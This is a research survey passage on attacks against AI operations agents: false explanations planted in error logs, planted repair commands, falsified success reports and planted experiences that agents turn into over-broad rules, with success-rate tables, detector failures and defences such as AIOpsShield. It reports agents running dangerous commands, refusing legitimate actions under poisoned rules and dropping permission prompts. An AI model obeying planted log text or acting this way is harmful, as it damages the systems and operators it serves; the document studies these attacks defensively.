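The attacker in the study has no account with special rights and no inside knowledge of the system, such as which model the agent uses, which inputs the system records, or whether a person reviews the agent's advice. The attacker can only use the public website or programming interface. Some of the attacker's requests cause errors, and the error records then contain a false explanation and a harmful remedy.

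Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the three applications in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that imitates real IT systems. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Flash adds supervision of the agent's steps and can draw on past failures. In each trial, the attacker pursued one of three harmful remedies. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent submitted the harmful remedy.

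| What varied | Option | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Return to a version with known security flaws | 93% |
| | Add an untrusted source of software | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

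The attacks succeeded in an average of 90% of trials, or 162 of 180, although the paper's breakdown of failed attacks lists 20 instead of 18. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o because it was better at noticing that the false entries looked malformed and had no reason to be there. Even so, the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 submitted the harmful remedy 82% of the time. The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders could influence only its traces, which recorded requested web addresses and garbled the attacker's text. In a further test, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs when the agent inspected the systems on a schedule, without an alert.

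In these figures, an attack succeeds when the agent submits a recommendation that matches the attacker's goal, though a careful engineer could still reject it. Another language model judged whether each recommendation matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments and found no mistakes, but with so few checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The applications also had no real fault during the trials, and the attacker's own requests caused the errors. In a real breakdown, an agent would also have evidence of the actual fault, and the study doesn't show how often a false entry would still mislead the agent.

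### Why a false explanation works where a command fails

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection, in which planted text tells the model to abandon its task and do something else. They combined ten well-known openings, such as asking the model to ignore its previous instructions, with the same kind of harmful remedy. They tested these on the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, where their own attack had worked most easily. None succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it and diagnosed something else in 42.9%, and ran out of rounds in the rest.

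In the earlier version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of text relates to the agent's task. The agent would have to leave its task to obey a command, and developers train models to refuse such commands. A false explanation fits the task, because the agent is already looking for a cause and a remedy. The agent can then follow its instructions faithfully and still do harm, because the evidence is wrong. The researchers call the technique adversarial reward-hacking, since the attacker plants a shortcut that looks like a finished diagnosis.

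Similarly, in the two-tool experiment, Kimi K3 never obeyed a planted order but did follow misleading lessons it had written itself.

Agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would find it correct. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard if the reviewer sees only the agent's report without the records behind it.

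### Detectors and newer models

Existing detectors gave little protection. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line the agent read. PromptShields from Microsoft and Prompt-Guard 2 from Meta flagged none of the false entries, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text, but they were far too lenient for this task.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) found much the same with planted commands that resembled official repair instructions. Microsoft's detector and an open-source classifier each flagged one of 32, and Google's detector flagged none. All three flagged the same text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log. This supports a second explanation from Pasquini and colleagues, that detectors do badly on machine records because developers train them mainly on ordinary prose.

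Shah also tested eight models under three prompts, with 160 runs per model for each prompt. One prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, another told it to investigate only, and a third told it to carry out any fix it identified. The table covers the first two. Its last column covers 50 runs in which the records were harmless and the agent was allowed to fix problems. It gives the share of those runs in which the agent still tried to run a dangerous command. The test program intercepted every command, so none ran.

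| Model | Followed planted command, fixes allowed | Followed it, investigation only | Dangerous command after harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
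| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The false records affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 despite its rate of zero in the first column. It never followed the planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 19.4% of runs, compared with none after harmless records. Llama often treated any repair step in a log as an instruction, which makes an agent unsafe even without an attacker.

Telling the agent only to investigate worked for most models, but it also stops the agent from repairing anything. Shah recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring a person's approval for changes, and checking each proposed command against fixed rules. These measures limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis but don't make the diagnosis more accurate. Neither study tested more recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which may be harder to mislead.

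### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

The defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' words from the telemetry before the agent reads it. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a unique marker through every public input it can find. Developers can add inputs that it missed.
2. The program searches the telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write.
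3. A language model writes templates that recognise those fields in future records.
4. Whenever the agent requests telemetry, the defence replaces the text in those fields with a label.

A record of a failed login would then show "User#12" instead of the text the visitor typed. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one unknown user has failed to log in 200 times. The original records stay intact for engineers.

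The defence produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. However, the defence and the attack use the same software to find public inputs, so the test shows that replacing text works in the fields this software finds, but doesn't measure how many fields the software misses.

To measure the defence's effect on normal work, the researchers tested the Flash agent, running on GPT-4.1, on 12 tasks with real faults. It attempted each task three times with the defence and three times without. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. This is reassuring but imprecise, because the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not reveal any harm from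 the defence.

The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor types. If a booking page crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the defence would hide the agent's best clue, the apostrophe, behind a label. Pasquini and colleagues argue that operations work rarely needs the text visitors type, but their tests support this only for these two faults.

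They also describe several cases that the defence does not cover:

- An outsider may find an input that the setup missed. Developers have an advantage here, because they can read the source code.
- Some telemetry may lack a regular structure, so that no template can separate the outsider's text from the rest.
- The templates themselves may be wrong. The researchers advise developers to check them by hand.
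- An attacker with more access could corrupt another source that the agent reads, or install a malicious tool among those it uses.

A software update could add new messages with new fields, so developers would presumably need to repeat the setup after each release.

Manivannan and Alharthi propose a milder treatment for an agent that investigates break-ins. They would keep the client's text, including clues like the apostrophe, but limit its length, mark where it begins and ends, and tell the model to treat it as data. This might work well against commands, but a false explanation is already presented as data, so labeling it as data gives the agent little reason to doubt it. Their prototype doesn't include this protection yet, and they haven't tested it.

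### False reports that build up

A false record in the inner loop affects one diagnosis, but many small falsehoods in an outer loop can change what an agent recommends to everyone. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries according to how often code that uses them has run successfully. An attacker falsely reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one. The agent concludes that the malicious library is more reliable and begins to recommend it.

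The agent may keep recommending a malicious library after the false reports stop. The library can do its visible job while it steals data in the background, so users who follow the recommendation may honestly report success, because the signal covers only whether the code ran.

More data would not solve the problem. If p is the library's true success rate, f is the share of reports that are false, and q is the success rate that the false reports claim, then the measured rate approaches

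(1 − f)·p + f·q

Collecting more reports reduces random error, because some reports are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shift caused by false reports, which are all wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the secure library works 90% of the time and the malicious one 80%, and that a fifth of the reports about each are false, with false failures for the secure library and false successes for the malicious one. The secure library's measured success rate then approaches 0.8 × 90% = 72%, and the malicious library's approaches 0.8 × 80% + 20% = 84%. The table shows how often the malicious library would have the higher measured rate.

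| Reports per library | All reports honest | One-fifth of reports false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 65% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

When reports are false, a larger sample makes the wrong choice almost certain instead of protecting the agent from bad luck, as it would with accurate ones. A statistical test would not reveal the problem, because the difference between 72% and 84% is real in the agent's data.

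### Planted experiences that become general rules

An attacker can also mislead an agent without a false record of success or failure. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn past cases into rules for later tasks. The attacker, an ordinary user with no direct access to the agent's memory, submits unusual cases where an approach that is wrong for most tasks is right. Each case includes a warning that not using the approach would lead to disaster. The agent then writes a rule that applies the approach far too broadly.

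In one example, the agent read about trips ruined by extreme weather and concluded that it must check the forecast before every booking. It later did so for an indoor business meeting, which wasted a tool call. A medical agent learned to prefer the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences. It then chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, a similar but less dangerous disease.

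The researchers planted ten cases for each kind of task. The table gives the percentage of later, ordinary tasks that the agents got right. GPT-4o ran in a simple agent, and GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

| Model and task | No memory | Memory, no attack | Memory, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 82.6 | 91.4 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.3 | 87.1 | 42.9 |
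| GPT-4o, tool use | 93.9 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96.0 | 98.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.7 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4, tool use | 98.3 | 100 | 96.5 |

In the tool-use tasks, the attack was meant mainly to waste money. It raised the average number of steps per task from 1.18 to 2.87 for GPT-4o and from 1.31 to 3.08 for GPT-5.4.

The warnings caused most of the errors. With GPT-4o, the agent misapplied the intended rule in only 10% to 18% of later tasks when the cases included a correct solution but no warning, and in 52% to 72% when they also included warnings. Because the disasters in the warnings were invented, the study gives weaker evidence about experiences that are correct in every part.

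Wang and colleagues suggest that agents trust rules they have written themselves more than text from a user. That may contribute, but it can't be the main cause, because the attack still succeeded in 34% to 65% of tasks when the agent reread the planted cases without writing a rule. Wang and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, since GPT-4o mini applied the planted rules less often than GPT-4o. In the telemetry study, however, the stronger model was safer. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, since a more capable model is better at noticing that a false log entry is out of place but also generalises more from planted cases.

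Checking content had a limited effect on the attack. A model that screened cases and memories for errors and harmful material reduced the attack's success rate in mathematics from 59% to 40%, but brought four other attacks on memory or prompts below 15%. Two other defenses tested the rule instead. Searching for a wider range of cases before writing the rule lowered the attack's success rate to 27–46% across the three kinds of task, and having several agents debate the rule lowered it to 21–31%.

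In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a security program correctly identifies a real attack but learns a rule so broad that it also refuses legitimate actions. *SkillPoison* (2026) uses successful experiences to create skills that omit the conditions under which they work. Agents can also overgeneralize without an attacker. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent turns a user's one-time permission into a standing rule not to ask.

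### Checking where feedback comes from

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attack had little effect when planted cases were a small part of what the agent reviewed, and it was strongest when every case was planted. In the formula, adding honest cases lowers f, the false share, but collecting more reports from the same mixture leaves f unchanged. Checking sources can lower f directly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three such checks for reports of success and failure, but have not tested them. A developer can compare the reports that users' software sent with those that arrived, to detect changes made in transit. The developer can also look for a single customer or account that supplies most of the bad results for one tool, and audit the settings to see whether someone has redefined what counts as success.

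The library example shows what the second check could achieve. Suppose the 1,000 reports about the secure library include 200 false ones, all from one account, and 800 from honest users who sent one each. If the agent counts each account once, the measured rate rises from 72% to 89.9%, almost the true value. But if the attacker spreads the false reports across 200 accounts, the rate stays at 72%. The check therefore works only where new accounts are expensive or hard to create.

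Source checks also have to examine the individual fields of a record. In the telemetry attacks, the server wrote the log entries and nobody altered them afterwards, so comparing the sent and received records would have found nothing wrong. The attacker supplied only the text in certain fields. AIOpsShield works because it tracks the source of each field instead of trusting the whole record.

Knowing where information came from doesn't establish whether it is correct. One cautious policy would let an agent use outsiders' text to decide where to look, but require evidence from fields that outsiders can't write before it changes anything. None of these studies tested that policy. Logging each step also helps after a mistake. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), splitting a diagnosis into four logged stages made it possible to find the stage that had failed, correct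 it and rerun the diagnosis from there.
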